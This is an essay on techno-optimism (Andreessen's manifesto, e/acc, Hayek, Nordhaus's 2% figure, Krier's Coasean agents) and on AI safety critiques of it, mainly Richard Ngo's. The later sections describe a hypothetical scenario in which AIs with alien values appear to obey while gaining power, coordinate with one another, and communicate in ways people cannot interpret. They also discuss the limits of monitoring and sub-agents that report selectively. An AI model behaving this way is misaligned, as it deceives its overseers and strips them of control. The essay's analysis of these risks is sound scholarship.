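# Techno-optimism and its critics in AI safety

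## What techno-optimism is and how AI safety came to argue with it

Techno-optimism is the view that we can expect technology to make the world better by human values, provided that the people who develop it are free to decide what to invent, build and trade. Many of its critics readily admit that history offers it considerable support. Since the eighteenth century, technology and markets have made people far healthier and wealthier, often despite determined opposition. The critics discussed here come from AI safety, the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale and how to prevent it. They doubt that expectations based on steam engines and vaccines apply to a technology that may itself make decisions.

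An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, unlike a simple chatbot, which answers one question and stops. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match those of the people it acts for or affects. A badly aligned agent may still be very good at achieving something nobody wanted. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so the term also covers futures in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs.

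### What counts as optimism

Philosophers disagree about how much a techno-optimist has to believe. John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. This standard is demanding because the good must outweigh the bad overall. A world that technology had made much less bad, but that was still bad on balance, would not meet it. Danaher thinks strong versions of the view are hard to justify and defends only a modest one built around human agency.

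Peter Königs, replying to Danaher in 2022, thought the standard was misplaced. He argued that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world a much better place is surely an optimist, even if she has never considered whether the world's good outweighs its bad. The standard fits single technologies even less well, since a person can have high hopes for the gene-editing tool CRISPR without thinking it will tip the balance of good and evil. Königs also argued that people mostly ask whether to be optimistic in order to decide whether to unleash technological development, regulate it or stop it, and for that they need to know only whether technology will improve matters.

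Because nobody knows in advance what a technology will do, Königs defines optimism about a technology in terms of its whole range of possible outcomes, rather than as the belief that it will make things better. An optimist believes that this range is favourable, meaning that, given the value and probability of each outcome, we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. In two of his three scenarios, the range is favourable. One technology is certain to bring a net benefit, and another has a high probability of a large benefit and a small probability of negligible harm. In the third scenario, a technology has roughly an 80% chance of a net benefit and a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Königs counts anyone who believes this of a technology as a pessimist about it, even though they think it will probably do good.

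Several well-known estimates for AI resemble that last scenario. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects figures for what insiders call p(doom), a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Elon Musk has put it at around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent AI researchers, at 10–20%. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome. None of these figures deserves much weight as a measurement, because other guesses run from 99.99% down to "less likely than nuclear war", some people include the collapse of civilization or loss of control while others mean only extinction, and Hinton himself calls such figures wild guesses. They do illustrate why the definition of optimism matters. If it meant only thinking that AI will probably turn out well, all three men could be optimists, but by Königs's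 definition they probably are not.

The head of an AI company can be a pessimist about AI in Königs's sense, which compares the arrival of a technology with the status quo. A developer may prefer the status quo but think it can't be kept, because somebody else will build the technology anyway.

Königs leaves open how small the risk of extinction must be before we should welcome superintelligent AI. A simple calculation, which is not his, shows where people are likely to disagree. Suppose we judge by expected value, where G is the gain over the status quo if things go well and L is the loss if humanity dies out. A gamble with an 80% chance of G and a 20% chance of L is worth taking only if 0.8G is greater than 0.2L, so G must be more than a quarter of L. Someone who counts only people alive today, and who thinks AI could cure most of what kills them, might conceivably accept that gamble. Counting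 future generations makes L enormous. It may also raise G, but if the alternative is to build AI later and more safely, G includes only the benefits lost by waiting, which are presumably a small part of AI's total benefits.

Optimists also differ over how much effort a good outcome takes. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith separates the belief that progress will continue from the belief that it will be good for people, and notes that people can hold either belief actively or passively. A passive optimist expects the result to come by itself. Smith calls himself more of an active optimist about both. He thinks technology usually improves life for most people, though not always, and that policy strongly affects whether it does. An active optimist could support a good deal of AI safety work without changing his views.

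### From the Enlightenment to the Extropians

Königs's definition leaves out who develops the technology and under what conditions. The techno-optimists who argue with AI safety care a great deal about both, and their insistence on freedom has a long ancestry. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) gives a version of that ancestry in a closing list of "patron saints" that includes Adam Smith. He also appeals to the Enlightenment values of free discourse and of challenging experts. Enlightenment thinkers made individual liberty a political principle when that was still radical, and they tied it to the hope that free inquiry would keep improving the human condition.

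By the 1960s and 1970s the argument had turned to whether growth could continue. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome, a group concerned with the limits of growth, warned that the Earth was running short of resources. Julian Simon, an economist on Andreessen's list, took the opposite view of population. He called people "the ultimate resource" because more people bring more ideas and technology. Virginia Postrel, also on the list, later recast the dispute as one between dynamism, meaning open-ended experiment, and stasis, meaning a world engineered for stability.

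The Extropians, a group around the philosopher Max More, took these ideas furthest in the 1990s. They hoped that science would remove the limits on human life, including its length. *The Extropian Principles*, posted to the group's mailing list in 1996, include "spontaneous order", which meant support for individual liberty and for decentralized, voluntary coordination. A later version, which More describes in Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, includes perpetual progress, practical optimism and an open society. More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that environmental activists exaggerated visions of doom for their own purposes. He thought the environment needed care, since Extropians planned to live long enough to suffer from its neglect, but he wanted to protect it through private ownership, including of the air.

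### How the AI safety field began

At least one founder of AI safety grew up in this tradition. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that at age nine he read the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to Ehrlich and the Club of Rome. He came away seeing the dispute as one between the scientists and engineers behind every rise in living standards and the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth.

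Yudkowsky still thought in 2008 that this picture was mostly right about regulation. He cites an estimate that the slow approval of drugs in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year, by screening out harmful medicines, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful ones. (One of his readers objected that the estimate leaves out all the quack remedies that nobody brings to market because a regulator exists, which seems a fair point.)

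Yudkowsky's doubts began in 1997 or 1998, in a debate about molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical engineering of matter molecule by molecule. Fellow technophiles claimed that defence against its misuse would be easy, and some talked of unbreakable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that offence had been ahead of defence since 1945. During the debate he realized that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at stake; he had previously thought only of individual lives. The calculations about drug approval weigh some lives against others, and a society that gets them wrong can correct itself later, which is impossible after extinction.

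At first he concluded that humanity should run "full steam ahead" on AI to have it before nanotechnology arrived. He had wanted to do that anyway, and only later came to see the conclusion as a mistake. This is one man's memoir, written a decade after the events, and is little evidence of how other people came to the field. But it makes it hard to dismiss AI safety as the work of people who never understood the case for technology.

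AI safety remained a small field for years. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which turned to the risks of AI in 2005, and to a blog he started with the economist Robin Hanson in 2006. The blog led to LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI gathered. Many of them belonged to the rationalist community, an internet movement devoted to clearer thinking, or to effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Wealthy entrepreneurs gave the research some support, but Asparouhova compares this to the way a financier might support the arts.

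ChatGPT's success in late 2022 changed that. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause, for at least six months, work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI".

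Asparouhova finds this behaviour anomalous because technologists have usually championed their inventions while outsiders worried, but here the technologists were worrying before there was any demonstrable harm. She suggests several motives, such as courting regulators, a taste for turning social problems into mathematics, and a wish to feel important during an industry slump. Any of these may be true of some people, but none bears on whether the danger is real. Her remark about demonstrable harm is also out of date. In September 2026 Axios cited recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, though it also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

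### Effective accelerationism and the manifesto

Opposition to AI safety got a name in May 2022, when an anonymous Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Its supporters want people to speed up technological development deliberately. Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, had trained as a physicist and worked on machine learning at a large technology company. The idea came from late-night pandemic conversations among engineers who felt that their employers had taught them to be ashamed of their work. The name was a joke at the expense of effective altruism. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos recalled in a discussion preserved as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

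The theory followed in July, when Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out what they called a physics-first view in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, and that life and intelligence are products of that tendency. They see capitalism as a further form of intelligence, because competition moves resources to whatever helps civilization grow. In their view, regulators cannot steer such a complex system because they see only part of it and work with crude models, and their interventions suppress the variety that lets the system adapt. They conclude that it is best to let the market find uses for new technologies. Much of this restates the Extropians' spontaneous order in the language of thermodynamics. But the two founders also disclaim any particular allegiance to biological life, which few earlier techno-optimists would have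 done.

The founders were less hostile to AI safety than their slogans suggested. According to Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, both said repeatedly that they supported efforts to align AI with human welfare. But they rejected fear as the main guide to innovation.

Andreessen gave the cause a much larger audience with his manifesto of 16 October 2023, which listed Jezos and bayeslord first among its patron saints. He had published an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", that June. In the manifesto, Andreessen bases his case mainly on markets as the source of prosperity, endorses accelerationism by name, and calls preventable deaths that result from slowing AI "a form of murder". He describes his enemies as bad ideas rather than bad people. He writes that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for six decades under various names. His list of those names starts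 with "existential risk" and later includes sustainability, tech ethics and risk management.

That placement caused much of the friction with AI safety, because it treats a claim about probabilities as a symptom of low morale. In the manifesto, Andreessen neither estimates the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong nor argues that the chance is small. In Königs's terms, he describes the good outcomes at length and leaves out the rest of the distribution. He does address a related worry, that technology removes choice from our lives because machines make decisions for us. He grants that this is "undoubtedly true" but replies that the material abundance machines create gives us more freedom than they take away. That reply is reasonable for a thermostat or a navigation app, but he does not address the harder question of whether it still holds when machines make most of the decisions that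 matter.

Andreessen also denies that techno-optimism is a political or utopian philosophy. The journalist David Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the manifesto does look political, since it lists statism, central planning and regulatory capture among its enemies. Other reactions differed more over how to treat risk than over technology itself. Fortune (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told an audience that same week that people who want to stop AI are wrong, because AI is the solution and not the problem. Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, replied to Andreessen in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that he was a techno-optimist too. But he took this to mean working to recognize and address the risks, while Andreessen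 had cast people who do that as the enemy.

### The claim in dispute

Many of the critics in AI safety want most of what the optimists want. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) observes that deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it, and asks how to keep the benefits while providing enough safety. Not every opponent of accelerationism feels this kinship. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the technology industry, dismissed e/acc's founders as fanatics.

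Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who replied to Andreessen at length, goes further in his praise. He thinks techno-optimism was fundamentally correct for almost all of human history, that people still badly underrate technology and individual liberty, and that most attacks on the optimists show little grasp of history or economics. He writes that he wishes he could support techno-optimism without reservations.

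Ngo also gives the clearest short statement of the disagreement. He summarizes the optimist position as the claim that people generally improve the world, judged by human values, when they are free to decide for themselves. An optimist can accept this summary because it allows for wars, frauds and failed inventions as long as the world generally improves. Ngo accepts the claim about humans, but objects that once AI agents make many of the decisions, they will push the world towards their own values, which may or may not match ours.

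## The techno-optimist case for leaving people free to decide

The claim that free people tend to make the world better by human standards needs an argument behind it, and techno-optimists seldom set one out from start to finish. Andreessen's manifesto is mostly a string of declarations that begin "We believe". But those declarations draw on a long tradition in economics, and in the right order they form an argument with five steps:

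1. People know their own needs and circumstances better than any planner does.
2. People exchange things voluntarily only when both sides expect to gain.
3. Prices and competition spread what works and put an end to what fails.
4. Most mistakes are local, and people can correct them.
5. So free decisions add up to improvement, judged by the values of the people who make them.

None of this requires people to be wise or kind. The comparison is with a world in which somebody else decides for them.

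### Knowledge that no planner can collect

The idea that people closest to a situation know best owes most to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In the 1930s and early 1940s, some economists thought that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that getting the information was the whole difficulty. If one person knew every resource and preference, finding the best plan would be an exercise in logic. But much of this knowledge is dispersed, meaning that facts about needs and circumstances are spread among individuals and no central planner holds them all.

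Hayek gave everyday examples. A shipper earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that will soon be gone. Somebody in a factory notices that a machine is idle. Facts like these change from day to day, and statistics leave them out because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that planners must leave decisions that depend on such facts to the "man on the spot". He also thought that only individuals know how much their various ends matter to them, so a planner doesn't know what people want or what they have.

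Hayek himself limited the argument by granting that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. A shopkeeper knows what her customers like for lunch but has no special insight into whether a food additive causes cancer. Dispersed knowledge is therefore a strong reason not to direct a whole economy from one office, but a much weaker reason to oppose a safety rule based on general scientific facts. Andreessen does not address this difference when he invokes Hayek against central planning and then lists the "credentialed expert worldview" among his enemies.

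Some economists now ask whether AI could give a planner the knowledge that Hayek thought out of reach. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that even if Hayek was right about decentralization, AI may have changed the situation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, developed the idea in a model with a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. They use the model to examine who should own the assets, which matters because ownership affects how hard people work at things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

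When the managers' knowledge cannot be recorded and passed on, the chain as a whole does better if they own the cafés, which is a formal version of Hayek's conclusion. When AI can record and pass on that knowledge, the answer depends largely on λ, the factor by which coordination by headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α, the fraction of the return before that multiplication that the manager could get alone. Central ownership is sure to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. Given how the model divides the proceeds, better coordination under central ownership adds (λ − 1)/6 to a manager's incentive to work, while losing the option of going it alone subtracts α/2. If a manager could get half the return alone, the threshold for λ would be 2.5. Central ownership can still produce more below the threshold, for instance when headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

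Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is already moving local knowledge to the centre. They suggest that an analyst at Walmart's headquarters, with detailed sales data and machine learning, can now know more than a local shopkeeper about which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream. They report that early evidence largely fits their predictions of larger firms and less autonomous local managers. However, that evidence comes from less powerful AI than the kind they have in mind, which could do all the cognitive work that humans do. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, thinks their framework rightly highlights the possibility of centralized power.

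In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier rejects the picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) as one all-knowing mind. Krier works on policy at the AI company Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. He thinks this picture repeats the central planner's fallacy. He expects the expense of running a very general model for every small task to favor a wide variety of specialized and personal AI agents, each acting for someone in particular. This is a forecast about engineering and ownership, and it could be wrong. Hayek could take it for granted in 1945 that knowledge was dispersed, but optimists who rely on him today also need AI to develop as Krier expects.

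### How strangers come to serve one another

Knowing what you need is of little use if nobody will supply it. Andreessen quotes Adam Smith's remark that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence. He also cites the economist David Friedman's observation that people do things for others out of love, for money or under force. Love does not extend to millions of strangers, and Andreessen thinks history has shown that force works badly. A sale needs neither, because both sides can walk away. If it goes through, both must expect to be better off than they would be without it. They may be mistaken, so the argument also depends on people having some way to discover their mistakes.

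Prices help coordinate people's decisions without central direction, as Hayek illustrated with the example of tin. Suppose that somebody finds a new use for tin, or that a source of supply disappears. The price rises, and people who use tin economize without needing to know which of the two happened. Some switch to other materials, which makes those scarcer, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although perhaps only a handful know the reason and nobody has given an order. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches a few dials. He was impressed that people move in the right direction at all, though he did not think the results were perfect and noted that the system works less well when prices are rigid.

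Competition imposes what Andreessen calls market discipline. A seller whose customers stay away either learns or leaves the market, so nobody has to know in advance which sellers deserve to survive. He also says that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, although his own list of enemies includes both. Noah Smith's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* questions this hostility to monopoly, noting that the laboratories of big monopoly companies produced the transistor and generative AI. Their profits sheltered these companies from competition, so they could afford research that others would profit from. If Smith is right, some of the most important inventions came from places where market discipline was weak.

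### Mistakes and who corrects them

Andreessen holds what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which he describes as taking people as they are, testing ideas against experience and expecting change to come at the margin. When change is marginal, a failed product hurts its maker and some customers, and everyone else learns from it. When technology itself causes a problem, Andreessen expects more technology to solve it. Among other examples, he cites the Green Revolution, which raised crop yields, as an answer to starvation, and vaccines as an answer to pandemics.

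Julian Simon's view of people as the ultimate resource supports this confidence, and Andreessen extends it to wanting a population of 50 billion or more. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who is optimistic that problems can be solved, as saying that we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and we are all responsible for it. This supports Noah Smith's active kind of optimism well, but it gives much less reason to expect that problems will be solved without special effort, because an open future can also go badly.

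Noah Smith uses a parable to describe correction. A band of people lives off a grove of fruit trees. They invent a way to cook and digest the seeds, and for a while they eat better. But new trees had grown from the seeds they used to discard, so the grove dies out and the people go hungry. Smith thinks they should learn to plant some of the seeds rather than give up cooking them. This seems right, provided they learn to plant before the last tree dies.

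Smith's historical cases give regulation a role that Andreessen leaves out. Smith credits labour, consumer and environmental regulation with making factory work tolerable, making meat, cars and air travel safe, and cleaning up the air and water, all of which took many years. So when optimists say that people can correct their mistakes, they have to count voters and legislators as well as customers.

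Andreessen is much warier of regulation, especially under the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology when they cannot rule out serious harm. He says the principle would have prevented virtually all progress since the taming of fire. He has a point, because people often learn what a technology does only by using it, and requiring proof of safety first would prevent that. But trial and error works only if the errors are survivable. A critic can accept the argument's claim that *most* mistakes are local and still worry about the few that would be global and permanent.

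### What counts as improvement

Even if people learn from their mistakes, it isn't obvious that their decisions add up to a better world. Noah Smith explains why they might. He describes technology as whatever expands what a society can consume, and so its collective set of choices. Technology doesn't always widen each individual's choices. Mobile phones and the internet, for example, have made it much harder to live off the grid. But a society that has these technologies could make room again for people who don't want them, while the society of 1960 couldn't choose to have them. Smith treats gross domestic product as a rough measure of this kind of choice, since it records what people choose to pay for, although it leaves out leisure and inequality.

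Smith says that people should have as much choice as possible, even though they will sometimes choose things that make them unhappy. He calls this a moral intuition that he cannot prove. The optimist's conclusion is easier to defend when it doesn't depend on happiness, because surveys showing that rich societies are no more contented than poor ones don't refute it. But the conclusion also claims less, since if a better world is partly just one in which people get more of what they choose, it is unsurprising that free choice leads there.

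Smith acknowledges a gap between collective and individual choice. Societies often choose things that individuals do not want, such as sending them to prison. His optimism therefore requires him to believe that, over the long run, societies tend to use their new powers in ways that leave individuals freer. He admits that they often do not. The Soviet Union invented important technologies but impoverished its people, and he calls China's digital surveillance a stern challenge to his view. Markets alone cannot close this gap. On his account, the outcome depends on whether some form of liberalism eventually prevails, and the argument from exchange and prices does not show that it will.

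### Those outside the bargain

A sale that benefits buyer and seller can still harm somebody else. Economists call such side effects externalities, and Krier cites a 1986 paper by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz which showed that they are the norm when information is imperfect and markets are incomplete. Governments usually respond with taxes and bans. Krier prefers the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal. Some pollution might continue, but the neighbour would get enough in return for both to be better off than under a total ban or with no limits. Such deals are rare because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement.

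Krier thinks AI agents could make these costs very small. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma broadcasts a high price for letting diesel trucks into the street. A truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest way to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price at once. In another example, ten thousand residents instantly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions. Krier also proposes a way to deter homeowners from blocking a building project by demanding an absurd sum. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same clearing price. An owner who asks too much then risks losing the deal without increasing their payment.

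If this worked, far fewer harms would need a regulator, which would considerably strengthen the case for free decisions. So far it is only a proposal. Before anyone can bargain, someone must also decide whether the family has a right to clean air, so that the truck's operator must pay them, or the operator has a right to use the street, so that the family must pay to keep the truck away. Krier himself mentions a related problem described by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.

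Another difficulty is that a market weighs people's wants by how much money they can pay or would accept. Poor residents will often accept less than rich ones to breathe diesel fumes, so trucks in Krier's scheme might well end up in poor streets with everybody's agreement. He is aware of the danger, and observes that a polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, a wealthy resort area near New York. Coalitions would give poor people more bargaining power, and for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood he would give each person an equal vote regardless of wealth. That is sensible, but he thereby concedes that willingness to pay is the wrong measure for some decisions, and people must then settle politically which decisions those are.

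Andreessen replies to worries about inequality by pointing to falling prices, which have the same effect as a rise in income for everyone who buys. He quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everybody else, and extends it to the browser, the smartphone and the chatbot. He also sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, since markets create the wealth that pays for it. The Coke argument works well for anything that factories or software companies can copy cheaply, but not for things in limited supply, such as quiet streets.

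Noah Smith accepts that the growth of human population and production has so far brought destruction on most other animals, because human choices are not theirs. He sees definite moves towards better stewardship in rich countries but thinks the problem still needs fixing. His concession matters for the whole argument, which promises improvement by the values of those who decide. Animals have no money or votes, and people not yet born can't take part either, so both benefit only if the participants happen to care about them.

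Even the participants may come to wish they had chosen differently. A purchase shows what someone wanted at the time, but a smoker may spend years regretting it. An optimist can answer, in Hayek's spirit, that regret proves people make mistakes, but not that an official would make fewer on their behalf. Krier suggests that agents could also help people resist later temptations. For example, a health insurer might offer a discount to someone who lets their agent discourage them from buying sugary food. This assumes that what a person wants when they sign up should count for more than what they want when they are later tempted by biscuits. Most of us would probably agree in the case of biscuits, but the five steps include no general rule for choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences.

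### Nordhaus and the 2% figure

In his manifesto, Andreessen cites work by the economist William Nordhaus to argue that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the other 98% goes to society. He concludes that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

The number is genuine. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a plain-language digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports Nordhaus's estimate that Schumpeterian profits, meaning profits above the normal return to investment and risk-taking, were 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation. The estimate covers the American economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus calculated it with a model of the whole sector, not by adding up what individual inventors earned.

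The estimate that innovators capture 2.2% of the social surplus overall rests on two others. Innovators capture about 7% in the first year, and their profits from the innovation then shrink by 20% a year as rivals imitate it, patents expire and better products arrive. After ten years they get less than 1% of the annual benefit, and the public gets the rest. In a simplified calculation, with a constant annual benefit and future benefits discounted at a rate r, the innovator's overall share is 7% × r/(r + 0.2), which is 2.2% when r is about 9%. At a discount rate of 3% the share would be only 0.9%, because the distant years, when the innovator gets almost nothing, would count for more.

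In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators received only a minuscule fraction of the social returns. In the earlier work, he also applied his estimates to the dot-com boom. If the new technology companies had kept 90% of the surplus they created, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in the stock market between 1995 and 2000. On his estimates, it should have risen by about $400 billion.

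Andreessen reports the finding fairly, but it supports less than he wants. The 2% is an average across very different industries. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gains, while nobody can own a better method of weather forecasting once it is public knowledge. The estimate also excludes the normal return on investment that innovating companies earn, and it does not measure how the public's share is divided between rich and poor. The data stop in 2001, so they cannot show how much today's AI companies will keep.

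The most important omission is harm to third parties. A writer on the optimists' side, at the economics website Econlib, asked whether Nordhaus, who also studied climate change, had weighed the public's 97.8% share against the damage from the carbon fuels that powered most of those innovations. The benefits might well outweigh the damage, but somebody has to make the comparison, because the inventor's share of the surplus doesn't show how large the surplus is after subtracting the harm. For example, a company could keep 2% of the gains from a product that hurts bystanders more than it helps its users.

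Noah Smith uses the same fact to argue that governments should pay for much more research, a conclusion that suits Andreessen's politics less well. He expects too little innovation otherwise, since few people will spend their lives in a laboratory discovering things that others will profit from. Philanthropy doesn't solve most social problems, he says, and innovation that depends on it will fall short too.

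### Who the deciders are

Each of the five steps assumes that people make the economic decisions. Prices carry information about what people want because people do the buying, and competition weeds out what those buyers reject. Hayek came close to stating this premise when he criticized his fellow economist Joseph Schumpeter for describing goods as if they acted on each other almost "without any intervention of human minds". He was criticizing a theory, and in 1945 nobody needed to ask whether an actual economy could work that way.

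Andreessen sees that machines might matter here, but he responds mainly by assertion, writing that "all the machines work for us" and that we will always be the masters of technology. His one real argument is that abundance more than makes up for the loss of choice he concedes.

Abundance gives people more options, but delegation reduces their part in choosing among them. If a family's income doubles, it can afford to live in many more places. If software picks the house, though, the extra options help the family only as far as the software picks what the family would have wanted.

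People already accept some of this loss for convenience. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf, describes users as trading some decision quality for less effort. Krier likewise expects a personal agent's model of its owner to be very good but never perfect. The trade is reasonable for someone who can judge the results and replace a bad agent, much as she would change banks. It gets worse as agents take on work she cannot easily check. Andreessen cannot answer that problem with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, because Smith was explaining why human beings with needs of their own find it worthwhile to serve one another.

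## The objection that AI agents will act on values of their own

Ngo thinks human intelligence and agency have been the main forces shaping the world so far. People imagined outcomes they wanted, worked out how to reach them and kept trying, so it isn't surprising that the results have mostly suited people. His objection to techno-optimism is that AI will soon be able to do the same. He expects this to happen in two stages.

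In the first stage, people use AI as a tool, and free individuals can do much more with their freedom. The dangers grow along with the benefits, because software that helps one chemist find a medicine may help another find a poison. Ngo doesn't know which will grow faster, and he thinks nobody else does either, since the answer depends on uses that nobody has thought of yet. He already worried about war, exploitation and reckless uses of technology before AI, but he says he would still be a techno-optimist if those were the main problem. He changes his mind because of the second stage, in which AI systems become agents with their own values.

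### From longer tasks to a different world

If a woman asks an AI agent to organize her elderly father's care for a year, her instructions will settle far less than if she had asked it to book a train ticket. The agent has to decide whether he should keep using the stairs, which affects both his safety and his independence, and whether to tell her about a fall he would rather keep quiet. Ngo expects agents to make more of these value-laden judgements as they take on longer and more complex tasks. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* makes the related point that AIs will often have to extend human concepts to new situations. For example, nobody can fully specify today what privacy should mean for a kind of record that doesn't exist yet.

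An agent can have values in the sense that matters here without having feelings, as long as it regularly settles questions such as safety versus independence in the same direction. One decision about an old person's staircase changes almost nothing, but Ngo expects hundreds of millions of people to use copies of a single model every day. A slight preference for safety over independence, repeated in that many homes, could change how a whole society treats its old people. This is how Ngo's agents would push the world towards their own values.

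Ngo thinks this could go well, because humans are often selfish and short-sighted and AIs might look after our moral values better than we do. He considers it most likely that we will train AIs to be wise and kind, and that they will act as teachers and mentors who help us become better people without overriding our judgement. But he fears that AIs will develop alien values and appear to follow instructions while consistently making choices that increase their own power and reduce ours. These AIs would start with very little power, and people could shut down any they caught. But Ngo expects AIs to coordinate with one another far better than humans can, communicate in ways we cannot interpret, and become embedded in the economy.

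Ngo's argument is therefore about what optimists are entitled to assume. When AI agents make many of the decisions, free decision-making will improve the world by human standards only if the agents' values are close enough to ours, and Ngo thinks nobody yet understands how AI motivations develop or carry over to new situations. He refers readers elsewhere on how likely the bad outcome is. An optimist who thinks good alignment is very likely could accept the whole argument and remain an optimist, but her optimism would then depend on a claim about engineering that Adam Smith's and Hayek's arguments don't support.

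### How delegating to AI differs from hiring a person

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your ends. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the economic theory of this problem to AI and lists three information gaps that cause it. A homeowner who hires a builder can face all three. She cannot fully judge his competence beforehand or see whether he skimps on the insulation before closing the wall, and even if she finds out that he did, she may be unable to prove it in court.

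In idealized principal-agent theory, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent serve her even though he wants something else. When she knows less than he does, things can go wrong even if their goals are identical. So the size of the information gap matters as much as the difference in values. With human workers the gap has limits, because a homeowner, for example, can pay a second builder to inspect the first one's work.

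Ngo argues that the problem can become very severe when agents are far more capable than the people they act for. If an AI agent designs a bridge by methods that no engineer can follow, a second engineer cannot check the design, and people would have to decide whether to trust a second AI too. Supervising AI work that people cannot easily check themselves is called "scalable oversight", and *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats its viability as a key open question.

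AI agents have some advantages over employees. A developer can test the same agent on thousands of made-up situations before giving it a real job, and can keep a complete log of what it did. However, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that the principal sees only these traces, not the agent's internal condition, and that monitoring reduces the losses from delegation without eliminating them. An AI agent may also change after receiving a task, for instance if its developer updates the model, and it may pass part of the work to other agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) finds the familiar information gaps within such systems, because each sub-agent sees material that it doesn't automatically share and may report selectively. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* includes the sensible rule that a sub-agent must never receive more authority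 than the agent that delegated to it.

Copying AI agents creates a problem with no close equivalent in hiring people. Suppose a million people each have a 1% chance of making some serious mistake. If they decide separately, about 10,000 of them will make it and the rest can learn from them. If they all rely on copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of having a flaw that causes this mistake, probably nobody will make it, but there is a 1% chance that everybody will. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but optimists can no longer assume that most mistakes are local, since after a shared failure there may be no unaffected competitor to switch to. On the other hand, a developer who notices the flaw can repair every copy at once, which nobody can do with a million people.

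Ngo thinks the risk from superhuman agents is more like political instability than financial loss. A client who loses money to a dishonest estate agent can sue him or hire another, but a general who commands the only army can remove the government that appointed him. In Ngo's view, careless principals could likewise lose control entirely.

### How closely an agent's values have to match

Delegating to an agent can make sense even if its values differ from one's own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial adviser whose clients would rather not pay his fees but employ him anyway because he is better at investing. The paper argues that whether to delegate depends on the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and its "reach", meaning the options available to it.

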